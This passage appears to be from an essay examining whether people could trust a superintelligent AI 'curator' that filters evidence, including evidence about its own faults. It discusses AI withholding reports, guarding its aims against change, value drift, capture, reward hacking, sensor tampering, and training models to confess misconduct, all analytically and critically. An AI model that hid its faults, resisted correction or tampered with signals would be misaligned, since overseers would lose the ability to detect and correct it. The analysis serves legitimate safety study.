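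Christiano didn't present this as the most likely future. He assumed that society handles AI more competently than he expected and that the technical problem is somewhat harder. The story is useful here because nobody in it sets out to hide anything from the public; people ask for a world without bad reports, and the machines provide one.

The machines in the story don't care about people, though, and Christiano blames this for the outcome. In a later discussion, he explained that each machine is individually misaligned because it looks for plans that people will judge good in hindsight. He thought properly aligned systems would explain the risks to people as well as they could. Under the paternalist argument, however, even a curator that does care about people has a reason not to explain. Whether it would be open depends on what its designers meant by caring. A curator that cares only about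 how patients fare may hide its errors, but for one that also cares whether patients understand their own situation, hiding them is itself a harm.

### Effects on other beliefs

The philosopher Hrishikesh Joshi points to a cost of withholding evidence besides lost trust, even when the paternalist is right about the question it has in mind. Pieces of evidence interact, so an omission that improves one belief can damage another. He calls these effects epistemic spillovers.

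In his example, Mustard knows that Wadsworth killed Green, and wants Peacock to believe it too. Mustard doesn't tell Peacock that Scarlett was seen leaving the house that evening, because Peacock knows about Scarlett's bitter divorce from Green and he fears she would wrongly blame Scarlett. Peacock correctly concludes that Wadsworth did it. But she also knows that Scarlett works in insurance and has gambling debts, which Mustard doesn't know. If Peacock had been told about the sighting, she would also have worked out that Scarlett was helping Wadsworth with an insurance fraud.

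The same thing could happen with the drug if a curator withheld the liver reports to prevent a scare. A pharmacist who read them would have noticed that all the patients were also taking a particular antifungal medicine. The drug might be dangerous only in combination with that medicine.

To avoid this, a paternalist needs to know the truth about the drug, what each person already believes, and how the withheld evidence would have combined with those beliefs on every subject it touches. Joshi doubts that human experts can manage this. Political partisans, for instance, misjudge what their opponents think, and the most active ones tend to misjudge it more. Experts also know narrow fields, while questions such as climate policy span many. An expert who withholds something must either ignore its effects in other fields or make judgements outside their competence.

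Spillovers could be good as well as bad, but Joshi replies that people usually interpret new evidence reasonably well, so withholding it will do harm more often than good. He accepts paternalism in confined settings such as classrooms and trials. A maths teacher can foresee most of what an omission will do to a young pupil. In a trial, the verdict matters far more than any side effects on the jurors' other beliefs, and the jurors can look up whatever they like afterwards. A curator that filtered evidence for a whole population would have to keep doing so indefinitely, so people would never reach a point where they could look up what it had withheld.

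Much of this objection might not apply to a superintelligence, which might largely overcome the two human limitations Joshi describes, narrow expertise and ignorance of other people's evidence. It would have expert knowledge in nearly every field, and might predict each person's inferences better than that person could. It could itself notice the antifungal medicine and warn people about it.

But superior foresight helps less when the belief at stake is about the curator. Suppose the curator wrongly thinks that the disease causes the liver failures. It correctly predicts that a doctor who saw the reports would begin to doubt this explanation. Because it believes the explanation, it mistakenly counts her doubt as an error and preventing it as a benefit. Predicting her reaction better wouldn't fix this unless the curator also found the mistake in its own reasoning. If its aims had drifted,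 it might judge the effect correctly by its own standards and still withhold the reports because those standards had changed.

### Who controls the filter later

Even if the curator is right about the drug and about everyone's reactions, someone else may control it later. If the curator already withholds information that would needlessly reduce people's trust, its new controller would need to change that rule only slightly to hide the takeover, since news of it would reduce trust too. The controller would also know which doctors keep asking questions and what usually satisfies them. People would already be used to hearing nothing about the curator's faults, so nobody would find the silence strange.

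If the curator had regularly published its errors, a captor would find it harder to hide its control. For example, if the curator had announced about ten errors a year, at irregular intervals, there would be less than a 1 per cent chance of six months passing without an announcement by chance, so people would have reason to ask what had changed. A careful captor could avoid this by continuing to announce trivial errors, but it would have to make them convincing, and accomplices or outsiders might notice that they were trivial.

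A well-meaning curator could include this danger in its calculations. In the drug example, hiding an error saved 3.5 decisions out of 1,000. If an undetected takeover would spoil 500 of the 1,000, hiding the error does more harm than good once it raises the chance of such a takeover by more than 0.7 percentage points. But the curator would have to estimate that chance itself, and if it was overconfident about its own defences, it would again overestimate the case for secrecy.

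## Could the curator find and correct its own faults?

A superintelligent curator might be able to find its own faults without human help. It could keep every report it withheld, reread them whenever it learned something new, and have copies of itself argue that its current view was wrong. Human reviewers would be slower at this and would miss more. If the curator also guarded its aims and defences, people might lose little by being unable to check it.

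### Why an agent would guard its aims

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that most AI systems with goals would protect those goals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), where he calls the tendency "goal-content integrity". An agent that wants patients to be healthy can foresee that it would do less for their health if it came to want something else, so its present aims give it a reason to prevent the change. An agent that plans ahead and can influence what it will want later would have this reason even if nobody designed it to protect its aims. Bostrom allows some exceptions, such as an agent that changes its aims because others can read them and will reward the change.

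An agent that wants to keep its aims might still fail to do so. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argues that advanced AI would make keeping them feasible. If AI could do every relevant task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, the paper concludes, an institution run by such AI could pursue almost any chosen aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. Human institutions change partly because their members age and die, and each generation passes on its values imperfectly. Software doesn't have this problem because a computer can copy it exactly.

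Comparing copies removes most of the remaining errors. If each stored copy of one of the curator's aims has a 1 per cent chance of becoming corrupted, and errors occur independently, a majority of three copies will be wrong about 3 times in 10,000, and a majority of five about once in 100,000. Storing the copies far apart also keeps a single fire or earthquake from destroying them all.

This keeps the stored aims intact, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that aims can also shift when the computer works perfectly. A curator has to keep learning, and if its values are mixed up with the rest of its thinking, as they seem to be in humans, learning may alter them. For example, its idea of "healthy" could change as it learned more medicine.

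Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could frequently reset its AI systems to an earlier, tested state, or use copies that have changed less to supervise those that have changed more. For a hard decision, it could start several original copies, give them the evidence in different orders and see whether they agree. They think it more likely than not that an institution could practically eliminate any internal drift it wanted to. They claim only that this is feasible, however, and they assume that the AI has first been given the intended aims. They also focus on AI of roughly human ability, where the testers are usually as capable as whatever they test.

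One of the more extreme precautions is to avoid arguments that might change one's values. Finnveden and colleagues describe an institution that builds simple AI systems to recognise such arguments, so that its main systems never meet them. If the institution were powerful enough, it could also stop everyone else from investigating them. Even incoherent values could last indefinitely this way. A curator that protected its aims like this would filter the evidence it sees as well as the evidence people see.

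### What self-checking would catch

The curator is best at finding its own factual mistakes, because it can test its beliefs against something it doesn't control. If it believes the drug is safe, it can compare liver failures in towns where doctors prescribe the drug with those in towns where they don't, or run a trial. It would probably find many mistakes this way long before people could.

Adding copies helps less when they all share the mistake, because majority voting removes only the errors that copies make independently. If a thousand copies have the same wrong account of how the disease damages the liver, they will all vote that the drug is safe. The curator could train some copies on different data to make them disagree more, but it would have to guess which of its beliefs to challenge.

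Value drift is harder to catch because the curator would check itself against the values that have drifted. Suppose its aim has shifted from making patients healthy to keeping them on treatment. It may still know that its designers wanted patients to be healthy, but it has no reason to treat the difference as a fault. Omohundro argues that an agent protects its current aims, which now works against the designers because the curator's aims are no longer the ones they intended.

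An original copy would still judge by the old aims, but it would not know what had happened since its designers stored it. Someone would have to brief it, and if the drifted curator wrote the briefing, the copy would be in the same position as the patients. Finnveden and colleagues note that a summary can easily make a good decision sound terrible if it leaves out anything crucial. It could just as easily make a bad decision sound good. Giving several copies different briefings would help, provided the drifted curator didn't write them all.

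Even a fully informed original copy might not settle the matter. The designers may have thought of health mainly as survival, and the curator may have learned to give more weight to pain. The original copy might call this drift, while the curator calls it a better understanding of health. Finnveden and colleagues think the line between the two depends on the original aims, which may not be clear enough to decide the case.

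Anyone who captures the curator also controls its checks. They could replace the original copy, retrain the supervising copies or ignore their alarms. Exact copying would then preserve the captor's aims. Finnveden and colleagues suggest, for example, that an institution could preserve the aim of always doing what a particular group of humans would have wanted. A superintelligence could make a break-in very unlikely, but people who already had legitimate control over it wouldn't need to break in.

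Stability would also preserve any fault present at the start. If the designers told the curator to measure health by hospital records, a million exact copies would all do the same. Human institutions have often dropped bad aims because newer members didn't share them. Finnveden and colleagues warn that very stable institutions could pose an existential risk if their values were poorly chosen and too inflexible. They add that some kinds of stability may be crucial for humane values or liberal democracy to survive in the long run.

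### Learning from people it has informed

The curator could instead keep its aims open to correction by asking people what they want and whether they are satisfied. But their opinions would depend on what it had shown them.

In the earlier drug examples, the curator received 30 reports and passed on 10. Now suppose doctors would send 30 reports if they suspected the drug, but two thirds of them blame alcohol because the curator's filter has kept them from reading about liver damage from the drug. The curator itself then receives only 10 reports, which is what it expects from a safe drug. It could survey the patients, but most would say they were happy with the drug because they had heard nothing bad about it.

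A model by Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, helps show how large this effect could be. The three, who work at Google DeepMind, were studying personal AI assistants and how people's values change, but the same loop would affect a curator that learns from approval. Let $E$ be the values that would best suit current conditions, $V$ the values people hold and $M$ the AI's picture of people's values. Conditions change, so $E$ moves at a steady speed $v$. People learn from experience, which pulls them towards $E$ at a rate $w$, while the AI's influence pulls them towards $M$ at a rate $\alpha$. The AI updates its picture at a rate $\lambda$:

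$$\dot V=\alpha(M-V)+w(E-V),\qquad \dot M=\lambda(V-M).$$

After a while, all three move at the same speed. The AI's picture moves only when it differs from people's values, so it must trail them by $v/\lambda$. Because it trails them, it holds them back by $\alpha v/\lambda$. People must overcome this and also keep pace with $E$, so they need a total forward pull of $v+\alpha v/\lambda$. The pull is $w$ times their distance from $E$, so that distance must be

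$$\frac{v}{w}\left(1+\frac{\alpha}{\lambda}\right).$$

Tomašev and colleagues then add a number $\phi$, between 0 and 1, for how far the AI stands between people and the world. At 0, people see conditions directly. At 0.9, nine tenths of what they take to be current conditions is really the AI's picture of their own values. This has two effects. The pull towards $E$ shrinks to $w(1-\phi)$, and the lost part becomes an extra pull of $\phi w$ towards $M$. Putting both changes into the same calculation gives a distance of

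$$\frac{v}{w(1-\phi)}\left(1+\frac{\alpha+\phi w}{\lambda}\right).$$

As $\phi$ rises, people are held back more strongly and pulled forward less, so the distance grows without limit as $\phi$ approaches 1.

The table shows an invented case in which $w$, $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ are all 0.1 per year. It gives distances as the number of years conditions take to move that far. Without any AI, people would be 10 years behind.

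| $\phi$ | How far people are behind conditions | How far the AI's picture is behind people |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 years | 10 years |
| 0.5 | 50 years | 10 years |
| 0.9 | 290 years | 10 years |
| 0.99 | 2,990 years | 10 years |

The AI can observe only the last column, by comparing its picture of people with how they behave. That gap stays at 10 years however far the AI and people both fall behind conditions. People's trust doesn't change either, because in this model how much they use the AI depends on how well it matches their values. Tomašev and colleagues call this a "trust trap". An AI that judged itself by how well it matched people would find nothing wrong.

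The model treats $E$ as the right direction for people to move in, but Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that some social changes are harmful and that being slow to follow them can protect people. The model also assumes that the AI replaces the world with a picture of people's past values. A superintelligence with good instruments could instead give people an accurate picture of the world, which wouldn't hold them back in this way. But the superintelligence has no instrument for measuring what it ought to want. If it learns that only from people, it still depends on what it has allowed them to find out.

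### Learning from a corrupted signal

A capable enough learner might notice that the signal was misleading and allow for it. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies when this is possible. The paper distinguishes the reward an AI observes from the true reward, which measures what its designers care about. In one of its examples, an AI playing a boat-racing game scored highly by circling a lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while losing every race. In another, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward.

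Their first result is that no AI can be sure of doing well if the observed reward could be related to the true one in any way at all. For every possible world, imagine a second one where good and bad are swapped and the sensors are reversed too, so that the observed rewards are identical. The AI has the same experience in both worlds, so it behaves the same way. With rewards between 0 and 1, its true rewards in the two worlds add up to 1 at every step, so a higher reward in one means an equally lower reward in the other. Its worst-case shortfall is therefore at least half of the largest shortfall any AI could have. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because no observation can distinguish the two worlds.

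Whether the robot stays in the shower or goes off to bake cakes, it may be pursuing a false reward. For all it knows, the cake reward is false and the shower really is good.

Few real signals are that unreliable, so Everitt and colleagues next assume that only a limited number of situations give false rewards. Even then, an AI that can judge each situation only from inside it can do almost as badly as possible. This includes an AI that aims for the true reward and treats the observed reward only as evidence of it. If a bad situation looks excellent from inside, the AI never gets evidence that it is bad.

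Data from other sources can solve the problem. The AI can learn the true rewards if it can judge every situation from somewhere known to be safe, or from more than twice as many places as could be corrupted. If at most 10 places are corrupted, 21 are enough, because at least 11 of them are sound, which is a majority. For example, the robot could go to the kitchen and ask someone there whether standing in the shower was a good idea.

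A curator could ask millions of people about the drug, but they wouldn't be separate sources if they had all learned about it through the same filter. One fault in that filter could mislead most of them. Everitt and colleagues note that without some limit on corruption, an AI can't tell a world where nothing is corrupted from one where everything is corrupted consistently. An independent channel would therefore help the curator as well as the people.

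Everitt and colleagues also suggest that the AI could choose at random among the options that look good enough, instead of always taking the one that looks best. If at most one situation in a thousand is corrupt and good situations are plentiful, this limits the average loss in their simplest setting to about 6 per cent of the maximum reward. Random choice would protect a curator from an occasional false success, but would do little about a filter that made a large share of its decisions look successful.

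### Getting the curator to reveal what it knows

Sometimes the curator would know about the fault, and people would only need to get it to tell them. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC) named this problem "eliciting latent knowledge". In their main example, an AI guards a diamond in a vault that people watch through a camera. A thief could put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera, and the AI might know this when the people don't.

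Suppose people train the AI to answer whether the diamond is still there, and reward it when they can confirm the answer. The AI could learn to report what it knows, or to predict what a person watching the camera would believe. Both methods earn full reward in training as long as the camera footage is accurate, so the training doesn't determine which one the AI learns. A curator that learned the second method would answer "Is the drug safe?" with whatever a doctor would conclude from the reports it had let through.

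ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* raises the possibility that an AI can't tell the real outcome from a fake one. Suppose an AI predicts what the sensors will show after each possible action, and people use it to find actions that lead to good readings. Some of those actions achieve the goal, and others tamper with the sensors. The AI could make the same prediction in both cases and have nothing inside it that distinguishes them.

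ARC compares this with an old test for prime numbers. A whole number $n$ passes if, for every whole number $a$, dividing $a^n$ by $n$ leaves the same remainder as dividing $a$ by $n$. All primes pass, but so do rare non-primes called Carmichael numbers, the smallest of which is 561 (3 × 11 × 17). Someone using the test to search for a prime with an extra property might get a Carmichael number instead if few primes have that property. Similarly, a search for actions that lead to good health records might find one that falsifies the records.

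If an AI really couldn't learn to tell the two apart, neither rewarding it for honesty nor examining its inner workings would help. It wouldn't be lying, because in a sense it wouldn't know. The essay calls this situation extremely weird and gives no clear example of it, since mathematicians now have primality tests that Carmichael numbers don't fool. Still, its author guessed that there was only about a 20 per cent chance of a general result that such differences are always detectable and that this is enough to rule out sensor tampering. That doesn't imply an 80 per cent chance of disaster, because a rule can have exceptions and still hold in nearly every practical case, and ARC also considers other defences, such as adding many more sensors and making them harder to tamper with.

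Elicitation can't directly uncover an honest mistake, because the curator doesn't know it has made one. If people asked whether the drug is safe, it would sincerely answer yes. They would learn more by asking how many reports it had withheld and what those reports said, because it does know those facts.

### Models that report their own misconduct

Researchers have had some success getting current AI models to admit misconduct. In late 2025, OpenAI trained a version of its GPT-5 Thinking model to write a confession after its main answer. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* explains that the training rewards the confession only for honesty. Admitting that it cheated on a test raises the model's reward, so it has less to gain by hiding what it did.

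In tests designed to provoke misconduct, the model disobeyed its instructions and then failed to confess in an average of 4.4 per cent of all runs, including those in which it behaved well. Particle.news' *OpenAI Tests 'Confession' Channel to Get AI Models to Admit Misbehavior* gives an average confession rate of 74.3 per cent. If that is the rate among runs with misconduct, the model failed to confess about a quarter of its misconduct. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest*, OpenAI describes the work as a proof of concept, and it is unclear whether more powerful models could learn to appear honest in their confessions.

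A second project, *Training agents to self-report misbehavior* (Lee, Chen and Korbak, 2026), trained AI agents to call a reporting tool while they were covertly misbehaving. For agents based on GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, this cut the share of attacks that succeeded undetected from 56 to 6 per cent. Developers also still rely heavily on reading the reasoning that models write before they answer, which helps only as far as that reasoning reflects what the model is doing.

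These results are encouraging for misconduct that a model can recognise as misconduct. But a curator that withheld liver reports under its approved filtering policy would have broken no instruction, so it could honestly say it had nothing to confess. Training for honesty also requires a way to tell whether a confession is true. With a superintelligence, people might be able to judge only whether a confession sounded true, which is the same weakness as in the vault example.

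### How often would faults arise?

How much people would lose by being unable to detect faults depends on how often the curator develops them and how long they last. Suppose a sound curator has a 1 per cent chance of developing a lasting fault each year. If nobody ever finds it, the chance that the curator becomes faulty within 50 years is

$$1-0.99^{50}\approx 39\%.$$

If instead each fault has a 20 per cent chance of being found and repaired each year, the curator will be faulty about 5 per cent of the time in the long run, since $0.01/(0.01+0.20)\approx 0.048$. The figures are invented, and the next table shows how much the result depends on the yearly fault rate.

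| Chance of a new fault each year | Faulty within 50 years, without repair | Faulty within 1,000 years, without repair | Share of time faulty, with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 39% | over 99.9% | 5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 63% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.5% | 10% | 0.05% |
| 1 in a million | 0.005% | 0.1% | 0.0005% |

If the chance of a new fault were one in a million each year, losing the ability to detect new faults would hardly matter for many generations. If Finnveden and colleagues are right about what advanced AI could achieve, a rate that low may be possible, at least for faults that start with damaged data. Over a million years, the chance of at least one new fault would still be 63 per cent.

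The table assumes that the curator starts out sound. Suppose instead there is a 5 per cent chance that its designers gave it slightly wrong aims. Without repair, that chance is still 5 per cent after 50 years, however stable the curator is. With repair at 20 per cent a year, it falls to about half a per cent within ten years. So even if new faults are very rare, repair is still necessary unless people are very confident that they got the curator right at the start.

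The calculation also has to include the curator's own repairs. The curator might correct most of its factual mistakes within days. If so, the calculation matters mainly for value drift and capture, where self-repair is least reliable.

People would also have to find out the curator's fault rate. Even if they noticed every fault, 50 years without one would be only about 1.7 times as likely at a rate of one in a million a year as at one in a hundred, because a curator with the higher rate would still have a 61 per cent chance of getting through 50 years without a fault. If faults stayed hidden, a clean record would be equally likely at either rate, so it would be no evidence for the lower one. Engineers can estimate how often a computer part fails by testing thousands of copies, but nobody could run thousands of societies under superintelligent curators to see how many went wrong. People would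 have to rely on arguments about how the system works, and most of what they knew about that would have reached them through the curator.

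## Is it reasonable to trust a curator that nobody can check?

People who can't detect a curator's faults might still have good reasons to trust it. It would know far more than they do, and they already trust doctors and engineers whose work they can't check. Philosophers disagree about when such trust is reasonable. Some think it depends on whether critics are free to object, while others think people do best by following whoever judges better.

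### Mill on opinions that nobody may dispute

John Stuart Mill argued against silencing critics in chapter 2 of *On Liberty* (1859). He observed that people admit they can be wrong but rarely take precautions against it, and the precaution he proposed was to let anyone try to refute us. If critics have had every opportunity to show that an opinion is false and have failed, we have good reason to act on it, but the lack of a refutation doesn't count in its favour if we stopped them from trying. Mill thought that people could not be so sure even of Newton's physics if nobody were allowed to question it.

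Suppose people think there is a 5 per cent chance that the curator has a serious fault, and that free critics would have a 90 per cent chance of exposing such a fault within ten years. If critics are free and expose no fault in that time, the chance that there is one falls to about 0.5 per cent. If the curator withholds criticism, the chance stays at 5 per cent after ten years without an exposed fault. The curator may be sound in both cases, and may have withheld only bad criticism. People still have less reason to trust it if it withholds criticism, because they can't learn whether free critics would have found a fault.

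James Fitzjames Stephen, one of Mill's early opponents, objected that someone can suppress an opinion without claiming that it is false. Joshi's *The Censor's Burden* quotes his point that people may suppress an opinion because it is true and they think discussing it undesirable. A curator that withholds accurate liver reports to prevent a scare fits this description. Mill's answer was that an opinion's usefulness is also a matter of opinion, and just as open to dispute. Patients would therefore need to hear objections to the claim that the reports would do more harm than good, as well as the withheld objections to the drug.

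Physicists in 1859 had excellent evidence for Newton's theory, so Mill's claim about it can still seem too strong. In *The Epistemic Significance of Social Pressure*, Joshi answers that it matters whether people are allowed to question a theory, because the evidence they have may be a lopsided part of the evidence that exists.

He imagines three engineers looking after a dam. Local politicians have staked their reputations on it, so nobody welcomes doubts. All three engineers know two reasons to think the dam will hold: the materials are right and the structure is well engineered. Each also keeps quiet about a different reason to fear it will break. One knows that rainfall has been unusually high, another that the spillway has defects, and the third that the outlet pipe is poorly maintained. If all the reasons count equally, each engineer sees two reasons against one and concludes that the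 dam will hold. Together, they know three reasons to think it will break and only two to think it will hold.

An engineer who knows about the pressure should therefore be less confident, even though she doesn't know what her colleagues are hiding. Joshi calls the pressure a partial defeater, a reason to hold a belief less firmly without necessarily giving it up. He compares it to drawing marbles from the top of a shaken jar. Drawing eight blue marbles and two red ones would normally suggest that the jar contains more blue than red. But if the red marbles are heavier, they tend to sink, so the sample is much weaker evidence of what the jar contains.

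A defender of the curator could reply that its filter makes the evidence more representative by removing rumours that would otherwise spread too easily. Joshi allows for this kind of reply. If the red marbles contain iron and a magnet pulls them upwards, the two effects might cancel out. But someone who doesn't know how strong the magnet is can't trust the sample fully. In the same way, patients would need to know that the curator removed about as much as the rumours had added.

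Pressure against criticism also discourages people from looking for evidence. Newton's theory turned out to be wrong in some circumstances, which physicists might never have found if doubting the theory had put their careers at risk. Doctors who can't publish doubts about a drug have little reason to study it.

Joshi also considers a censor with no bias or bad motives and a public that is easily misled. He argues that even this censor needs a stronger justification than knowledge requires. A researcher who finds in a large study that one thing causes another may reasonably believe it, but can't reasonably refuse to look at any later study. To block all future evidence against a claim, a censor must be justified in thinking that no new evidence could matter. Joshi thinks a censor is very unlikely to have that justification for complex empirical questions.

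A superintelligence might meet this standard on some questions where no human could. But patients would also need reason to believe that it had, because a curator that wrongly thought it had met the standard would give the same verdict just as confidently as one that had.

### The case for setting one's own reasons aside

On the opposing view, people become less accurate when they keep checking a better judge against their own opinions. Joseph Raz and Linda Zagzebski defend preemption, the view that an authority's judgment should replace one's own reasons rather than be weighed alongside them. Raz developed the idea for political authority, and Zagzebski extended it to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012).

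In the earlier example, the curator judged 990 of 1,000 drugs correctly, and patients on their own judged 900 correctly. If each drug poses a yes-or-no question and a patient's errors are independent of the curator's, the two disagree on 108 drugs. The curator is right on 99 of these and the patient on 9. If she overrules the curator in a third of the disagreements, chosen no better than chance, she corrects 3 of its errors and adds 33 of her own. She then judges 960 drugs correctly, compared with 990 if she had always followed the curator.

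To get more than 990 right, she would have to be right in more than half of the cases where she overruled the curator. Since the curator is right 11 times as often as she is when they disagree, she would have to be more than 11 times as likely to feel sure when she is right as when she is wrong. If the curator were right about 9,999 drugs in 10,000, she would have to be over 1,100 times as likely. So the argument gets stronger as the authority becomes more capable.

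Zagzebski also cites experiments that the philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*. In these experiments, people predict whether a light will flash green or red. If the light is green 75 per cent of the time, people tend to guess green 75 per cent of the time, so they are right only about 62 per cent of the time. Rats always choose green and are right 75 per cent of the time.

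This argument still holds if there is a modest chance that the curator is faulty. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a fault has made it no more accurate than a coin toss. A patient who always follows it would still expect to be right about 97 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent on her own. She does better by following it unless the chance of such a fault exceeds about 18 per cent.

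Grundmann's *Preemptive Authority* gives a different argument for the same view. A pupil learns that Einstein rejected the idea that two events are always either simultaneous or not, although her everyday experience supports it. But Einstein had everyday experience too, and took it into account. If she adjusts his verdict to reflect her own experience, she counts the same evidence twice and moves away from the judgement of someone who weighed it better.

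This is like seeing objects that look red and hearing from a trustworthy colleague that they are under a red light. They still look red to you, but that is no longer a reason to think they are red. Philosophers call the colleague's information an undercutting defeater because it removes the evidence's support for the conclusion. Grundmann and Jan Constantin have defended preemption in detail along these lines.

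Grundmann restricts preemption to a person's reasons within the expert's field, and sets three conditions. The person must have no reason to believe that:

- she has evidence in the field that the expert lacks;
- the expert's judgement rests on reasons from outside the field;
- the same evidence would support several equally rational answers.

A curator captured by a drug manufacturer would break the second condition, since the manufacturer's sales are not a medical reason. But the condition concerns what the patient has reason to believe, and the curator would withhold the evidence of its capture. The patient would conclude that the condition held and set her own reasons aside.

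### Applying preemption to AI

In *Epistemic Deference to AI*, Lange (2025) asks whether people should extend preemption to AI systems that reliably outperform them. He thinks some systems could qualify as epistemic authorities even if they have no beliefs. He also sees the appeal of simply following them, since they don't get tired and may lack some human biases. But he concludes that the usual objections to preemption become more serious with AI.

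A system's record of success can lead users to assume it has already considered everything they know. AI can also shape what people read, often without their noticing, and may not show hesitation or other signs that would make them doubt a human expert. Some systems give a verdict without explaining it, so a doctor who sets aside her own reasoning to follow the verdict has no other reasoning to rely on. A superintelligence could presumably explain itself very well, but that would help only if its explanations were honest.

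Lange's alternative is a "total evidence" view, on which an AI's answer carries great weight but joins the user's own reasons. By default the user still defers. She withholds or reconsiders her trust in four situations:

- The question lies outside the field in which people have tested the system.
- There is evidence of systematic bias or repeated errors.
- A comparably reliable human or AI disagrees.
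- She has reasons that the system plausibly hasn't considered.

He thinks few current systems meet the requirements for deference, though some medical imaging tools come close when they have been through rigorous clinical testing and doctors can question odd results.

These exceptions would protect people much less under a superintelligent curator. The curator would filter any evidence of its own bias or repeated errors. There might be no comparably reliable source, and if there were one, people might never hear it disagree. Users might also doubt that they knew anything a superintelligence hadn't considered. Under Lange's rule, people defer when none of the exceptions seems to apply, so they could end up following the curator about as closely as they would under preemption.

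### Experts who abuse their authority

Larry Nassar, a doctor for the US women's national gymnastics team for many years, sexually abused hundreds of girls and young women, often while claiming to treat them. His patients lacked his medical training. If a patient had replaced her own reasons with his judgement about which procedures were legitimate, she would have had no way to recognise the abuse.

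In *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* (2021), Lackey uses the term "predatory expert" for someone who uses authority in a field as cover for abuse within it. She presents such experts as a problem for both the original versions of preemption and later ones designed to avoid the standard objections. A captured curator would be similar, because it would still understand medicine better than any patient, and whoever controlled it would use its expertise as cover.

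Jäger (2024), in *False Authorities*, replies that Nassar was never a genuine authority for his patients. Jäger defines an authority as someone who is in a position to help people reach their goals as inquirers, such as true beliefs or understanding, and who reliably uses his abilities to do so. A predatory expert systematically deceives the people who trust him, so he fails this test despite his competence. By this definition, nobody should have deferred to Nassar. But the definition doesn't help a patient who can't tell that he is deceiving her, and people under a captured curator would have the same difficulty.

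Zagzebski offers a more practical safeguard. If your doctor told you to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of your life, you could stop regarding her as an authority. Lackey doubts that this is consistent with preemption. She argues that the advice seems absurd only because of other things you know about pills, which preemption requires you to set aside. She also points out that members of many groups keep faith in recognised authorities who make outrageous claims.

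Grundmann agrees that Zagzebski's reply fails, but defends preemption differently. Reasons that have been set aside don't disappear, so they can still make a claim feel absurd, just as an optical illusion persists after we know it's an illusion. But this feeling is a poor guide to whether experts are right, because what experts say will often feel wrong to laypeople, who lack their training. In the Monty Hall puzzle, for example, a game-show host opens one of the two doors the player didn't pick to show that it hides no prize. Switching to the remaining door doubles the chance of winning, yet most people find it absurd that they should switch.

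Grundmann says people can use reasons from outside the expert's field instead of relying on the feeling. They may know that most other experts disagree, notice a contradiction, or know something from another science that rules the claim out. They can also use their own experience, as when a patient in terrible pain rejects a doctor's claim that she isn't. Grundmann works through eight outrageous claims and finds that people can reject six of them in these ways.

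A superintelligent curator would weaken nearly all of these defences. Patients would hear about other experts' disagreement only if the curator let them. The curator would also be the leading authority in the other sciences. A capable curator would rarely contradict itself where people could see it. Patients would still know they were in pain, but would need medical knowledge to tell whether the drug caused it.

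Grundmann concedes that if you lived in an isolated community without access to other medical research, you would have no reason to reject the doctor's advice about the 4,000 pills, and it could be rational to follow it. But he suggests that when so much is at stake, you might need a second opinion before you were justified. People who depended on a single curator might have nobody to ask for one.

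This concession is consistent, but it suggests that people who grew up under a faulty curator could trust it without making any error of reasoning. People still deciding whether to build one can foresee that they would have just as much reason to trust it after it went wrong. That is a reason not to give it complete control over the evidence about itself.

Preemption also requires a patient to set aside her own opinion, which she could use to detect a faulty curator. Lackey points out that she would get the same results by treating the authority's judgement as so strong that it always outweighs her own. The patient in the earlier example could write down her own opinion of each drug and still follow the curator. She would disagree with a sound curator about 11 per cent of the time, and with one that was tossing a coin about half the time. Ten disagreements over twenty drugs would be about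 14,000 times as likely with the coin-tossing curator as with the sound one.

Her opinions are a weak guide to drugs compared with a sound curator, but they are still useful for judging whether the curator is sound. Grundmann might object that they stop being evidence once the curator has given its answer, just as an object's looking red is no evidence that it is red when the light is red. But a white object would look red under that light too, whereas her opinions are right nine times in ten.

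Her record would reveal only a severe fault, though. If the curator's errors rose from 10 drugs in 1,000 to 20, her disagreements would rise from about 108 to 116, an increase she couldn't distinguish from chance. The method also works only if she forms her opinions independently of the curator. If she learned all her medicine from it, she might agree with it about the drugs it had misjudged.

### How novices recognise experts

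People who can't judge an issue themselves can try to judge the experts instead. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* explains that most philosophers have preferred this approach because experts' training gives them such an advantage on the issue itself. *Experts* (Goldman, 2001) identifies five kinds of evidence that a novice can use to choose between two experts who disagree, but a curator would have some control over all five.

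| Evidence | What a novice can look for | What the curator controls |
|---|---|---|
| Argument | One expert answers objections better than the other | Which objections people hear |
| Agreement | Other experts independently reach the same view | Which experts people hear from, and what those experts have read |
| Credentials | Qualified people have assessed the expert | What the assessors know, and whether people see their findings |
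| Interests | The expert has no money or position at stake | Evidence of who controls the curator and who benefits |
| Track record | The expert's past answers turned out to be right | Most records of how things turned out |

Goldman's novice also starts with two experts who disagree. Under a single curator, people might never hear from the second one.

Arguing well is a doubtful sign of reliability even in human experts, since some people argue well for false claims. Lackey thinks we should treat experts as advisers, weighing their evidence with our own, and judge them partly by how well they explain and listen. People can assess these abilities even when they can't tell who is right. But a superintelligence would presumably explain and listen superbly, and it would keep those abilities if someone took control of it.

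Goldman warns that agreement counts as evidence only if people reach their views at least partly independently. A thousand followers who believe whatever a guru tells them add no evidence beyond his word. Michigan State University, which employed Nassar, investigated a complaint about him in 2014 and cleared him after consulting some of his colleagues. Similarly, doctors trained on a curator's account of liver disease would provide little independent confirmation of it, even if they were honest.

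Track records look more promising, because novices can sometimes check the results themselves. A person who knows no astronomy can't judge an eclipse prediction in advance, but can look up on the day. A curator couldn't prevent this, and a long run of correct predictions would be good evidence of its competence. It would be much weaker evidence of its aims, because someone who captured the curator would have every reason to let it keep predicting eclipses correctly. People would have to assume that a curator that is truthful where they can check is also truthful where they can't, which is where a captor would have it lie.

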